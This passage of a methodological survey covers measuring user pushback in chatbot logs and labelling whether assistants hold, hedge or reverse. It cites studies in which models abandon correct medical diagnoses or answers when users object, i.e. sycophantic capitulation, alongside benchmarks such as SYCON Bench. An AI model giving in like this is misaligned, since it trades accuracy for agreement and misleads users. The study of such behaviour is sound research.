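The dense setting is the realistic one because nobody has marked the user's objections in a log. The judge has to tell objections from ordinary replies and track which answer each reply concerns. The sparse setting removes both problems. It also contains no ordinary replies that the judge could wrongly flag, so the new prompt's 100% precision there doesn't show how often it would raise false alarms in a log. On whole conversations, the same prompt missed nearly two thirds of the feedback.

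Even the dense setting is easier than a random sample of conversations, because its LMSYS half came from conversations in which Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already found feedback. Liu and colleagues counted feedback in 271 of the 327 user turns after the first. Flagging all 327 turns would give a precision of 83% and a recall of 100%, both higher than either prompt achieved.

The accuracies Liu and colleagues report are also puzzling. In the dense setting, the judge with the new prompt was right 55.4% of the time when it chose between positive feedback, negative feedback and none, but only 41.6% of the time when it chose between feedback and none. Merging the positive and negative labels can't lower accuracy, so the two figures can't come from the same set of answers. Perhaps the judge ran separately for each set of labels. The fall in recall from sparse to dense appears with both prompts,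 so it is easier to trust than any single percentage. Liu and colleagues used their hand labels to study how feedback changes over a conversation, because the judge's accuracy varied between categories.

### More recent judges

Mixtral and GPT-4o-mini are old models. Huang's judge, gpt-6.1-sol, is much newer. It was consistent when it labelled the same turns twice (kappa 0.91), but it agreed less closely with Claude Opus 5.5 (kappa 0.63 to 0.75 across five sets of 100 conversations).

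Agreement was lower when Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the judge and ran without extended thinking, at 0.53 on real users' turns. The 12-percentage-point gap between simulated and real users also disappeared, although this check covered only 100 conversations. The choice of judge may therefore matter as much as the definition of pushback.

Agreement between two models doesn't show that either is right, because both may make the same mistakes. Huang also compared the judge with two sets of human labels made for other purposes. In Liu and colleagues' data, 88% of the turns the judge called pushback carried a human label for negative feedback. Most later turns in that data carry such a label anyway, including polite requests for more detail, so the 88% is weaker evidence than it seems. Kappa was only 0.41 across 420 of these turns, but some disagreement is expected because the labels cover more than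 pushback.

The other set contains recommendation dialogues in which people had labelled disagreement. The judge's flags there were mostly right, but it missed more than half of the cases. Recall in WildChat could be higher or lower, because turning down a recommendation is not quite the same as disputing a fact. Still, the result suggests that using a newer model doesn't solve the problem of missed objections.

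Some of the turns the judge missed in WildChat were short. Huang had another language model read 20 brief turns in which a user sent a challenged request again, and the judge had missed 4 of them. Out of context, such a turn looks like an ordinary request.

Ngo, Rollet and colleagues (2026), in *Human vs LLM in Conversational Repair Annotation*, found a similar weakness outside chatbot logs. They studied moments when a listener interrupts to signal trouble and the speaker has to repair it, for example by repeating or explaining something. Language models labelled these moments in natural dialogues and in Dutch conversations about a task, but agreed only weakly with human annotators, especially on recognizing the signal of trouble.

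Ngo and colleagues read the models' explanations for their labels and found that the models relied on particular words rather than on the surrounding conversation. A signal of trouble isn't necessarily pushback, but either can be a single word whose meaning depends on what came before. Some explanations sounded reasonable but were misleading, so researchers who use a judge's explanations to check its labels may be reassured too easily.

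### Checking the quotations

After Mixtral labelled a conversation, a script written by Don-Yehiya and colleagues discarded any result whose quotation didn't appear in the user's messages or whose category wasn't one of the five. This is a simple way to remove invented quotations. The script can only remove flags, so it may improve precision but can't improve recall. It will also discard a real objection if Mixtral corrects the user's spelling while copying it.

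The check accepts a quotation from any of the user's messages, including the opening request, which can't be feedback because the assistant hasn't answered yet. Many of the passages that Mixtral returned without categories came from that request, and they could pass the check if quoted accurately. A better script would also require the quoted message to come after an assistant answer, and would record the message's position, since a quotation as short as "No" may occur several times in one conversation.

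Biswas and Lin avoided most of this by giving the judge one answer and one reply at a time and asking for a single label. Only 25 of their 489,308 pairs failed to get a valid label, though a valid label can still be wrong.

### Reading a sample by hand

Besides the flagged pairs used to calculate precision, Biswas and Lin's coder read 200 pairs that the judge had labelled "accepting" and 50 that it had labelled "not qualifying". The coder couldn't see the judge's labels, and agreed with 81% of the "accepting" labels and 92% of the "not qualifying" ones.

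The figure for "accepting" matters because any objection the judge missed must have been given another label. The judge labeled about 263,000 pairs "accepting" and 121,000 "not qualifying". At the audit's error rates, about 60,000 of these labels are wrong. The judge's recall would be 61% if all of those pairs were really checks or challenges (about 95,000 caught out of 155,000), and 100% if none were.

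Biswas and Lin don't report the correct labels, so the audit gives only a lower limit for recall. That limit covers checking and challenging combined. Recall for challenging alone could be lower, because some challenges may be labelled as checking. The calculation also ignores sampling error and depends on one person's reading of the codebook.

Researchers can estimate recall by reading a sample of unflagged turns as well as flagged ones. Suppose a judge flags 500 of 10,000 turns. A researcher reads 200 of the flagged turns and finds that 170 are real pushback, which suggests 425 real cases among the 500. The researcher then reads 500 of the 9,500 unflagged turns and finds 5 cases of pushback that the judge missed, which suggests 95 missed cases among the 9,500. The estimated recall is 425 / (425 + 95), or 82%.

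This estimate is imprecise because the 700 turns read contained only five missed cases. A 95% interval for the total number missed runs from about 30 to 220, so recall could be anywhere from 66% to 93%. Reading more unflagged turns would improve the estimate most, especially the kinds that judges tend to get wrong.

Biswas and Lin propose auditing the judge on both flagged and unflagged pairs, with extra mixed requests, corrections phrased as questions and short acknowledgements. At least two people would label the pairs without seeing the judge's output. The extra difficult cases would have to be weighted down to their real share of the data, or the judge would seem less accurate than it is.

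Human labels also contain errors. When a second annotator labelled 68 of Don-Yehiya and colleagues' conversations, agreement on whether a passage was feedback had a kappa of 0.65. Where both annotators saw feedback, they chose the same category 79% of the time. Liu and colleagues' annotators, who only had to separate positive feedback, negative feedback and no feedback, agreed slightly more, with a kappa of 0.74.

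Don-Yehiya and colleagues' guidelines also suggested that annotators could read only the user's messages at first and turn to the whole conversation when something looked like feedback. This saves a lot of time, but annotators can easily overlook a user who repeats a claim that the assistant has rejected. The 101 cases may therefore leave out some such objections, and if a judge found them, they would be counted as false alarms.

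### Correcting a count

If researchers know a judge's precision and recall, they can estimate how many real cases there are from the number it flagged. The number of correct flags equals flagged × precision. It also equals the true count × recall. Therefore

true count = flagged × precision / recall.

For Don-Yehiya and colleagues' test, this gives

134 × (58/134) / (58/101) = 101,

which is the number that the human found. It has to be, because precision and recall come from the same cases. The 58 correct flags cancel out, and the correction amounts to multiplying by 101/134. If Mixtral had found only 5 of the 101 cases and raised 129 false alarms, the formula would still return 101. A corrected count can therefore be right even when most of the flagged turns are wrong, and those turns would be no use for studying what the assistant did next.

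The formula is meant for unlabelled data. Mixtral flagged 173,859 passages in LMSYS-Chat-1M, and multiplying by 101/134 gives about 131,000. This estimate covers every kind of feedback, including praise. It also assumes that Mixtral's error rates across the dataset match those in 223 inoffensive English conversations from its beginning.

That assumption is especially doubtful for precision, which depends on how common pushback is. The judge in the example at the start, with a precision of 75% and a recall of 60%, wrongly flagged 20 of the 900 ordinary turns, or about 2.2%. If it labels another 1,000 turns with only 10 real cases at the same error rates, it will flag about 28 turns, of which 6 are real cases and 22 are not, so its precision falls to 21%. Using the old precision in the formula gives an estimate of 28 × 0.75 / 0.60 = 35 cases, more than three times the true number.

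In this situation it is safer to use the false-alarm rate, which is the share of ordinary turns that the judge wrongly flags. With N turns in total,

flagged = recall × true count + false-alarm rate × (N − true count),

and solving for the true count gives

true count = (flagged − false-alarm rate × N) / (recall − false-alarm rate).

With the numbers above, this is (28 − 22.2) / (0.60 − 0.022), or about 10, which is correct. The method works as long as recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same from one dataset to the next.

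If the judge finds some kinds of objection more easily than others, its recall will change with the mix of objections in the dataset. Suppose it finds 80% of objections that give a reason but only 20% of terse ones, and has no false positives. In a test set with 100 of each, it flags 80 + 20 = 100 of the 200 objections, a recall of 50%. In a new dataset with 40 objections that give a reason and 160 terse ones, it flags 32 + 32 = 64. Dividing 64 by the test set's recall of 0.5 gives an estimate of 128 objections, but the true number is 200.

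Even in the original test set, where the corrected total is right, four fifths of the flagged objections give a reason, compared with half of the real ones. Correcting the total does not change the mix of turns that researchers go on to study. If assistants respond differently to a bare "No" than to an argument, that mix will also affect the reversal rate.

Measuring recall separately for each kind of objection can solve part of the problem. In the new dataset, this gives 32/0.8 + 32/0.2 = 200. But it requires enough hand-labelled cases of each kind, and the judge must find at least a few of them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' test meets neither requirement for bare objections. It has only 13, and Mixtral put nothing in that category, so recall there is zero, precision is undefined, and the formula can't produce an estimate.

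## How often users contest answers

Published figures for how often users object range from about 8% to more than 90%. Most of the spread comes from what each study counted and which conversations it included. The table lists the main figures from public logs. All of them depend on imperfect labels, and the LLM judges probably missed some objections.

| Study and data | What it counted | Denominator | Rate |
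|---|---|---|---|
| Don-Yehiya and colleagues, LMSYS-Chat-1M | Any feedback | 223 conversations with at least two exchanges | 35% |
| Don-Yehiya and colleagues, LMSYS-Chat-1M | Pointing out an error | The same 223 conversations | At most 14% |
| Liu and colleagues, WildChat | Any feedback | 179 user turns after the first, in 34 conversations | 92% |
| Biswas and Lin, WildChat | Checking or challenging | 118,121 replies to a checkable claim or recommendation | 25.2% |
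| Biswas and Lin, ShareChat | Checking or challenging | 250,523 such replies | 30.3% |
| Huang, WildChat | Pushback | 855 replies to an assistant that clearly challenged the user | 20.5% |
| Huang, WildChat | Pushback | 922 replies to an assistant that endorsed the user's position | 8.2% |

All seven rates exclude single-exchange conversations, in which the user never replied to an answer. The rates would be much lower if they were calculated over all conversations.

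### Feedback in longer conversations

Don-Yehiya and colleagues found 101 cases of feedback in 77 conversations. Of these, 37 were rephrasings, 24 were requests for clarification and 9 were praise. The other 31 pointed out an error, 18 with a correction and 13 without. These 31 cases came from at most 14% of the sampled conversations. About a third of the conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M have a second exchange, so the share of the whole dataset would be less than 5%.

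The 31 cases are only a rough measure of pushback, because they probably include some repairs and leave out users who asked "Are you sure?" or insisted on a claim by repeating it.

If the sample is typical, LMSYS-Chat-1M contains about 334,319 × 31/223 ≈ 46,000 cases in which a user pointed out an error, or 4.6% of user turns after the first. Because this estimate is based on only 31 cases, sampling error alone means the true number could be between about 32,000 and 66,000. Even the low end would be plenty for a study of reversals, provided researchers can find the cases.

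The automatic search flagged 173,859 cases of feedback in 115,312 conversations, or 34.5% of those with at least two exchanges. The human annotator also found feedback in 34.5% of conversations, but the rates may match only because Mixtral's many false alarms and misses cancelled out.

Liu and colleagues labelled every user turn after the first, which shows how feedback changes over a conversation:

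| User turn | LMSYS-Chat-1M | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 43 of 74 (58%) | 30 of 34 (88%) |
| Third | 26 of 32 (81%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Fourth | 13 of 17 (76%) | 26 of 29 (90%) |
| Fifth or later | 24 of 25 (96%) | 85 of 86 (99%) |

The LMSYS column can't be used to estimate how common feedback is, because Liu and colleagues reused conversations already known to contain it. Of the 74 conversations, 42 ended with the second user turn. A conversation that short could enter the sample only if the earlier annotator had found feedback in that turn.

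The 34 WildChat conversations were a random sample, but clearly not of WildChat as a whole. All had at least two user turns, and they averaged more than five turns after the first, compared with 0.6 in WildChat-4.8M. Nearly half of the labelled WildChat turns were the user's fifth or later, so the 92% in the first table mostly describes long conversations in which people kept asking for changes.

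The rise in later turns may occur because users who are happy with the second answer usually leave, rather than because users become more critical. Someone who still wants a label on the y-axis writes again, and Liu and colleagues count that request as feedback. Biswas and Lin, who used narrower categories, found that the share of replies that checked or challenged an answer stayed fairly flat from the beginning to the end of longer conversations.

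### Replies that check or challenge an answer

Biswas and Lin studied 489,283 pairs of an answer and the user's reply, from 98,007 conversations in WildChat and ShareChat. About three quarters of the pairs qualified as replies to a checkable claim or recommendation. Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of qualifying pairs, with rates of 25.2% in WildChat and 30.3% in ShareChat. As a share of all pairs, these rates fall to 16.8% and 24.4%. The gap between the datasets widens because a smaller share of WildChat's pairs qualified.

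These rates combine "Where did you get that figure?" with "No, it keeps for a week." Biswas and Lin's table of consecutive replies allows a rough estimate for challenging alone. Each row shows what users did next after one kind of reply:

| Previous reply | Challenging | Checking | Accepting | Not qualifying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting | 10.1% | 8.2% | 64.8% | 16.9% |
| Checking | 17.4% | 21.9% | 43.8% | 16.9% |
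| Challenging | 34.6% | 10.4% | 39.9% | 15.0% |
| Not qualifying | 9.4% | 6.5% | 39.9% | 44.2% |

If these percentages held throughout a long conversation, the mix of replies would settle at about 54% accepting, 9% checking, 14% challenging and 23% not qualifying. The share of challenges would then stay the same from one reply to the next:

0.54 × 0.101 + 0.09 × 0.174 + 0.14 × 0.346 + 0.23 × 0.094 ≈ 0.14.

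On this estimate, challenges make up about 60% of checks and challenges combined. Applying that share to the overall rates suggests that users challenged the answer in about 17% of qualifying pairs, or 13% of all pairs. The method gives too much weight to long conversations, but its estimate that users checked or challenged 30% of qualifying answers is reasonably close to the 28.7% that Biswas and Lin report.

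The 13% estimate is almost three times the rate in LMSYS-Chat-1M, where users pointed out an error in 4.6% of later turns. The users, models and definitions all differed. Biswas and Lin treat any concrete alternative as a challenge, so their judge may have counted some changed requirements, such as a request to replace the beef with lentils.

### Which answers users challenge

Biswas and Lin also looked for features of an answer that made a challenge more likely. For each feature, they compared the ratio of challenges to acceptances for answers with and without it, controlling for topic, type of request, position in the conversation, answer length and model. A value of 2 means the ratio was twice as high with the feature.

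| Feature of the answer | Challenging | Checking |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 2.09 | 1.83 |
| Written-out web address | 1.80 | No stable estimate |
| Disclaimer | 1.67 | 1.47 |
| Visible reasoning text | 1.28 | 1.21 |
| Suggestion to verify the answer | 1.24 | 1.23 |
| Confident wording | 1.08 | 0.96 |
| Appeal to research, experts or reports | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| Uncertain wording | 1.04 | 1.10 |

The figure for web addresses is surprising, since a source should make an answer easier to trust. Users may have followed the link and found that it didn't support the claim. Many may also have asked for a source because they already doubted the assistant. Only 1.33% of qualifying answers contained a web address.

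Users responded in much the same way overall whether the assistant sounded sure or unsure, although this varied by subject. In conversations that began with a request for technical help, the ratio of challenges to acceptances was 14% lower after uncertain wording, while the ratio of checks to acceptances was 8% higher. A programmer who reads "this may be a version problem" has less to contradict and an obvious question to ask next.

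None of these features predicts well whether a particular user will contest an answer. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, Biswas and Lin's predictions scored 0.551 using features of the answer, 0.592 using the topic, type of request and position, and 0.621 using all the available information. Researchers therefore can't use such features to work out which answers users would have contested in a dataset that lacks their replies.

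Users don't seem to object less often to answers from newer models. In Biswas and Lin's WildChat data, users checked or challenged 20.1% of qualifying answers from a version of GPT-3.5 released in January 2024 and 34.8% of those from a November 2024 version of GPT-4o. In ShareChat, the rate was 37.6% for ChatGPT's reasoning models and 32.5% for its other models. Users weren't assigned to models at random, so they may have brought harder problems to the better ones.

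Don-Yehiya and colleagues also compared LMSYS-Chat-1M with conversations from a 2019 chatbot. Another research group had found 48 errors in 100 of the older conversations, but only 11 cases of feedback. LMSYS-Chat-1M had 41 cases per 100 conversations, excluding praise, which the older labels didn't cover. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest that people expect more from newer models and talk to them more naturally. This is plausible, but different people labelled the two datasets, and the users may have wanted different things.

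### A few conversations contain many of the disputes

Users contest answers much more often in some conversations than in others. Biswas and Lin ranked the 18,847 conversations with at least five qualifying replies by how often the user checked or challenged an answer. In the top tenth, users did so in at least 71% of their qualifying replies. This group included 14.0% of the conversations that began with a request for technical help, but 5.2% of those about writing.

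Users challenged an answer 34.6% of the time after challenging the previous one, and 10.1% of the time after accepting it. One explanation is that users object again when the reply to their first objection is unsatisfactory. Another is that some users object a lot, or have a problem that the assistant keeps getting wrong.

To separate these explanations, Biswas and Lin shuffled the order of the replies within each conversation. This removes any effect of one reply on the next without changing the number of challenges in each conversation. The difference was still 18 points, so about three quarters of the pattern comes from differences between conversations.

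This clustering reduces the amount of evidence in a sample. Biswas and Lin calculated an intraclass correlation of 0.207, which means that about a fifth of the variation in whether users checked or challenged an answer was between conversations. Suppose a researcher collects 1,000 replies, ten from each of 100 conversations. A standard formula gives the equivalent number of independent replies:

1,000 / (1 + (10 − 1) × 0.207) ≈ 349.

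The estimated rate of checks and challenges is then about as precise as an estimate from 349 unrelated users. The correlation for reversals could be higher or lower, because it also depends on the assistant. Researchers studying reversals should calculate that correlation separately or use only one contested answer per conversation.

### When the assistant disagrees with the user

Huang asked whether users push back more when the assistant disagrees with them. Huang took 868 assistant replies that challenged a user's stated position and 953 that endorsed one, each from a different WildChat conversation. An LLM judge then labelled the user's next message without being told whether a real or simulated user had written it.

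Among real users who replied, 20.5% pushed back after the assistant challenged their view and 8.2% after it endorsed their view. Whether the assistant was right made less difference than whether it challenged or endorsed them. Some users may push back after an endorsement because an assistant can agree with someone's opinion and still get a detail wrong.

Nearly four in five users who replied to a clear challenge did not push back. Another 5.7% said the assistant had misread their request, and 2.1% acknowledged the challenge. Most of the others continued the conversation in some other way, and some changed the subject. They may have accepted the correction or ignored it.

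Some users left without replying. In a random sample of 150 challenges and 150 endorsements that included these users, the share of answers that users contested fell to 14.0% for challenges and 6.7% for endorsements. Real users left slightly more often after a challenge, so excluding those who left omits some people who may have disagreed.

Even 14.0% is probably too high for challenges in general. The 8–10% in Huang's small random sample of challenges is close to the rate after endorsements, so disagreement that is less explicit may make little difference to users. The two main groups also came from different searches and differed in topic and date, and these differences may explain some of the gap between 20.5% and 8.2%.

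The main user simulator, the language model gpt-6-luna, pushed back after 27.1% of challenges and the same share of endorsements, so it showed no sign of reacting to disagreement itself. Other simulators pushed back more often after challenges than after endorsements: 33.8% versus 25.6% for gpt-6.1-sol, 43.4% versus 23.6% for Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.0% versus 33.0% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Opus and Sonnet came close to the real difference between the two rates, but they pushed back more than twice as often as real users. Claude Haiku 4.5 pushed back less often than real users, at 13.5% after challenges and 7.1% after endorsements. The Claude results come from only 200 conversations.

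### Failures without a visible objection

The rates so far are based on user objections. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) instead used language models to look for failures by the assistant in 100,000 English conversations from the first release of WildChat. They first excluded immediate refusals and conversations tagged as adversarial or explicit. They called a failure visible if the user reacted to it, for example by correcting the assistant, expressing frustration or repeating the request, and invisible if the user gave no sign of a problem. Some conversations contained both kinds.

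Potts and Sudhof found failures in 62,557 of 100,000 conversations. The failures were entirely invisible in 79% of these, visible in 12%, and a mixture in 9%. Users therefore reacted to a failure in about 13% of all conversations. Almost all of these reactions must have come from the 37% with more than one user turn, so about 36% of those longer conversations contained a reaction. This is close to the 35% in which Don-Yehiya and colleagues found feedback, and the two definitions overlap a good deal.

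The 79% is harder to interpret because the user wrote only one message in 63% of the conversations, which made any failure there almost certain to be invisible. Among conversations with more than one user message, the share fell to 50%. This figure is more useful for studying pushback because these users had written at least one reply.

Potts and Sudhof's most common type of failure was the "walkaway", in which the user stops replying before getting what they wanted, but satisfied users stop replying too. When Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 read the transcripts directly, they barely agreed on which conversations were walkaways, with a kappa of 0.16. Agreement rose to 0.81 when both received a list of signals that several models had already extracted from the transcript. Giving both models the same list makes them more consistent, but it doesn't show that the user was disappointed. The 79% may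 therefore include many people who got a good enough answer.

Potts and Sudhof then tested whether the results still held for newer models. They took 2,000 conversations with only one user message and had Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 answer those messages. The failure rate fell from 41.7% for the original answers to under 10% for the new ones. Opus 4.6 judged the answers, including its own.

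Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but this was almost guaranteed because no user saw the new answers. The test suggests that newer models make fewer mistakes on these requests, but it can't show whether users would notice the remaining mistakes. Users also objected to GPT-4o at a higher rate than to GPT-3.5. Together, these results suggest that the share of contested answers is a poor measure of how often a model is wrong.

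### Who contests answers

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, studied which users react to failures. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate how skilfully users worked with the assistant in about 27,000 conversations from WildChat-4.8M, and removed two unusual groups of transcripts before the main comparison. Among the most skilled users, 64% of conversations contained a failure, and 59% of those failures were visible. Among the least skilled, 24% of conversations contained a failure, and 12% of those failures were visible. Multiplying each pair of rates gives visible failures in about 38% of the most skilled users' conversations and 3% of the least skilled users'.

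The skilled users also brought harder tasks, which helps explain why they ran into more failures. But the comparison is partly circular, because users were rated as more skilled if they refined answers over several turns and less skilled if they accepted them passively. A user could therefore earn a high rating by objecting. It is safer to conclude that a small group of engaged users produces many of the objections than that skill causes people to object.

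One group of transcripts that Potts and Sudhof removed apparently comes from someone connecting the service to a group chat for the game Blockman Go. They estimate that WildChat-4.8M contains over 200,000 of these transcripts. Several people seem to be writing in the same conversation, so "No, that's wrong" may come from someone who never asked the question or be aimed at another player. All of these transcripts in their sample date from the spring and summer of 2025, so studies that cover those months should look for them.

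Nobody knows how well the people who object in public logs represent chatbot users in general. WildChat's users are anonymous, and *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) points out that researchers have no clear picture of their demographics. Hicke and Tomlinson could compare the activity and subjects of WildChat users with those of Copilot users, but that doesn't show whether WildChat users are unusually argumentative. Weighting the data to match the general public would require information that the logs don't contain.

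Contested answers also have a different error rate from other answers. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers, of which 200 are wrong, and users contest 20% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones. Users then contest 40 wrong answers and 40 right ones, so half of the contested answers are wrong, compared with a fifth of all answers. An assistant that reversed all the wrong ones and no others would have a reversal rate of 50% without capitulating on any answer.

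The same assistant would have a reversal rate of 20% in a scripted test that challenged all 1,000 answers. Both rates would be correct. The rate from the public logs is a good measure of how the assistant responds to the objections users actually make. But users didn't object to the other 160 wrong answers, so the logs can't show whether the assistant would have corrected them if challenged.

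## Labelling the assistant's next reply as holding, hedging or reversing

After finding a contested answer, a researcher has to work out what the assistant did about the objection. In the lasagne conversation, the assistant says that leftovers keep for three to four days (m1), and the user writes "No, it keeps for a week" (u2). Labelling the next reply, m2, takes five steps:

1. Summarize the position in m1 as one claim, such as "leftover lasagne keeps for three to four days in the fridge".
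2. Identify the claim that u2 disputes. Here it is the storage time, not the recipe.
3. Find the position on that claim in m2 and ignore the rest of the reply.
4. Compare the two positions.
5. Label the reply a hold, a hedge or a reversal, or mark it unclear if a reader can't identify any position.

The label describes a change from m1, so it depends on how firm m1 was. If the assistant first said "probably three to four days" and then says the same again, the reply is a hold despite the cautious wording. Labellers should summarize m1 before reading m2, because someone who has already seen "a week is fine" in m2 may remember m1 as more tentative than it was.

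A bare "Are you sure?" doesn't name a claim. The labeller then has to assume that the user doubts the main answer to u1.

### Separating tone from position

Tone needs its own label because assistants often apologize while repeating the same answer and sometimes change an answer without saying so. The table shows invented replies to "No, it keeps for a week."

| Reply | Tone | Position on storage time | Label |
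|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm sorry for the confusion. It keeps for three to four days." | Apologetic | Same | Hold |
| "You're right, but three to four days is the safe limit." | Agreeable | Same | Hold |
| "Lasagne keeps for a week. Reheat it until it steams." | Neutral | The user's | Reversal |
| "Three to four days is the usual advice, but it might last longer." | Neutral | Same, but weaker | Hedge |
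| "Three to four days in an ordinary fridge, or a week in a very cold one." | Neutral | Both answers | Hedge |
| "Sorry, I shouldn't have given a figure. I don't know." | Apologetic | Withdrawn | Reversal |
| "I can't give advice on food safety." | Neutral | None | Unclear |

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now*, show that agreeable phrases can be misleading. They asked ten models medical questions and challenged each answer four times. Gemini 2.5 Pro often told the user "You are absolutely right to push back on this", yet it kept its original diagnosis through all four challenges in 91.9% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used the same phrase but kept its diagnosis in only 16.1% of cases.

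Kim and colleagues suggest that the structure of a reply matters more than its stock phrases. Models tended to write "Yes, but..." replies when they kept their answers and "Yes, and..." replies when they gave in. This is an impression from reading examples, and a search for "but" wouldn't reproduce it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, never uses the word in one "Yes, but..." reply, where it agrees that a tumour mostly affects younger patients and then explains why the diagnosis still fits.

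Searching the assistant's next reply for its original answer doesn't work well. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) asked two small open models trivia questions and then challenged their answers. A simple script would count "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus" as sticking with Mars, because the reply contains the word. They had an LLM judge identify the answer the model finally committed to, ignoring any apologies and contradictions before it. The judge changed 17% of the script's labels for one model and 21% for the other, which raised the measured rate of giving in by about 18 and 24 percentage points respectively.

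Taking the final answer works well for trivia, where the answer is a name. It is riskier for long replies, in which the assistant may defend an answer for several paragraphs and then end with "but do whatever works for you". A labeller needs to decide whether such a line weakens the answer or is just polite.

*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) handles mixed replies by labelling phrases, rather than whole replies, as explicit refutation, indirect pushback, praise or confirmation. The study gave seven models requests that contained a false statement, so the pushback came from the model. When users asked for study resources or academic papers, 29.4% of the replies mixed pushback with praise or confirmation. These replies averaged 46.7 lines, only two or three of which contained pushback.

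Native speakers agreed well on the phrase labels, with a kappa of 0.80 to 0.89 across five languages. Gemini 3.5 Flash agreed with them somewhat less, at 0.67 to 0.78. The human figures may be inflated outside English, because annotators for the other languages started from labels suggested by a lead annotator. For replies to pushback, praise would count towards tone, while refutation and confirmation would help determine the assistant's position.

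The assistant can also keep its answer without the user noticing, so a "holding" label does not show that the user understood the assistant's position. In the same study, 300 crowdworkers rated false statements before and after reading a model's reply. English speakers rated the statement inaccurate 46.7% of the time after an explicit refutation, compared with 28.7% after only indirect pushback.

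### Partial corrections, refusals and code

When a user disputes two claims at once, the labeller should record a separate result for each. For example, a user might object to both the oven temperature and the storage time, and the assistant might reply, "You're right about the oven, which should be at 180°C. The leftovers still keep for three to four days." The assistant reverses on the temperature and holds on the storage time, which a single "hedging" label would hide.

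The assistant may also offer a compromise, such as five days. This replaces the original answer, so it is a reversal under the definitions used here, even though the assistant hasn't fully adopted the user's view. Some labellers will want to call it a hedge, so the codebook should specify which label to use before labelling starts.

A refusal such as "I can't give advice on food safety" doesn't repeat or withdraw the earlier answer, so "unclear" is the safest label. If the assistant says it shouldn't have given a figure, it has withdrawn its position, and the reply is a reversal. When m1 itself was a refusal, repeating it is a hold and complying is a reversal.

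Comparing the text of two versions of code can be misleading, because an assistant can rename every variable without changing what a program does, or fix a crash by changing one character. Suppose a user complains that a function crashes on an empty list. The assistant had presented the function as a solution, which implied that it worked. If m2 contains a version that handles the empty list, the assistant has abandoned that position and the reply is a reversal, probably a justified one. If the assistant posts the same function and explains that nobody should give it an empty list, the reply is a hold.

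The labeller first has to find the code in the reply. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) used a language model to extract the answer from each reply before scoring it. When a reply contained several blocks of code, they took the last function in the last block. This is a sensible default, but it gives the wrong function if the assistant ends by repeating the old version for comparison. When the user has supplied an input that makes the code fail, running the old and new versions on it is more reliable than comparing their text.

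### What researchers can borrow from scripted tests

Scripted tests have produced several measures of how models respond to disagreement, but most assume that the researcher knows which position the model should defend. Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, created SYCON Bench, a set of 500 scripted conversations with five user turns each. Sycophancy here means agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy or ethics. The benchmark has two main measures:

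- **Turn of Flip** is the first turn at which the model departs from the expected position, averaged over conversations.
- **Number of Flip** is how many times the model switches between the expected position and any other, averaged over conversations.

In the debate test, a judge compares each reply with an assigned argument and labels it "aligned", "neutral" or "against". Suppose the labels for five replies are aligned, aligned, neutral, against, aligned. The first flip comes at turn 3, and there are two flips in total because the model leaves the assigned position once and returns to it once. Moving from neutral to against doesn't count as another flip because the formulas only distinguish aligned replies from all others, so they don't separate hedges from reversals.

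The published Turn of Flip figures also need some care, because Hong and colleagues describe them as the number of turns for which the model kept its position, which is one less than the turn at which it flipped. They report an average of 0.83 for one model, which would be impossible if the figure were the turn of the flip, since turns are numbered from 1.

Hong and colleagues' judge worked best when the position was explicit. On replies from one model, its agreement with human labels had a kappa of 0.917 in the debates, 0.690 in conversations that tested whether the model challenged a stereotype, and 0.631 when the user's question contained a false assumption. They don't report Number of Flip for the last two because the models had no assigned position and changes were harder to interpret. Public logs resemble these two tests more than the debates, since nobody tells the assistant in advance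 which answer to defend.

Kim and colleagues' measure, Resistance, shows when models give in during a series of challenges. If C is the set of test cases,

Resistance(t) = (cases that have not flipped by challenge t) / (all cases in C).

They also calculate Turn of Flip, counting a case that never flips as 5 because there are four challenges. Two models can have the same average but behave differently. A model that always flips at the third challenge averages 3. A model that flips at the first challenge in half of the cases and never flips in the rest also averages 3, since (1 + 5)/2 = 3. Resistance after the second challenge is 100% for the first model and 50% for the second.

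Resistance also contains all the information needed to calculate the average:

Turn of Flip = 1 + Resistance(1) + Resistance(2) + Resistance(3) + Resistance(4).

For GPT-4o's diagnoses, this gives 1 + 0.736 + 0.575 + 0.463 + 0.386 = 3.16, which matches the published figure.

Only the first point on this curve, Resistance(1), carries over easily to public logs. It is the share of answers that survive one challenge, which researchers can calculate for any set of contested answers. In a scripted test, every model then faces a second challenge, but real users may leave after the reply to the first, perhaps because the assistant gave in or because they got tired of arguing. Conversations that reach a second challenge are therefore unrepresentative, and a curve based on them would reflect users' decisions to leave as well as the assistant's behaviour.

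Kim and colleagues' judge also gave only yes-or-no answers, so it had no label for a hedge. For open-ended diagnoses, they asked it whether the new answer contradicted or opposed the original one, which a hedge may not do. For research questions with the answers "yes", "no" and "maybe", moving from "yes" to "maybe" counted as a flip. Most models flipped more often on the research questions. Kim and colleagues suggest that the limited choice of answers made the models easier to sway, but the different treatment of hedges may explain part of the gap.

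The choice of judge also affected the results. Kim and colleagues mainly used OpenAI's o4-mini as the judge, but repeated the labelling for 500 cases with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Gemini models still came first and the Claude models last, but every model seemed to give in less under Gemini's labels. For most models, the largest drop in Resistance also came at a later challenge. The ranking therefore seems more reliable than the percentages.

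A limit on reply length may affect both the model's behaviour and the label. Kim and colleagues capped the Claude models' replies at 300 tokens (roughly 200 words) and left the other models at their default limits. A reply that begins "You're right to question this" may be cut off before the model goes on to defend its answer. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) examined length limits in multiple-choice tests of models with up to 8 billion parameters. Resisting pushback and accepting corrections seemed to conflict when the models had no room to finish reasoning, but not when they had more room. Some of the Claude models' poor results could therefore come from the cap, although nobody has tested this directly.

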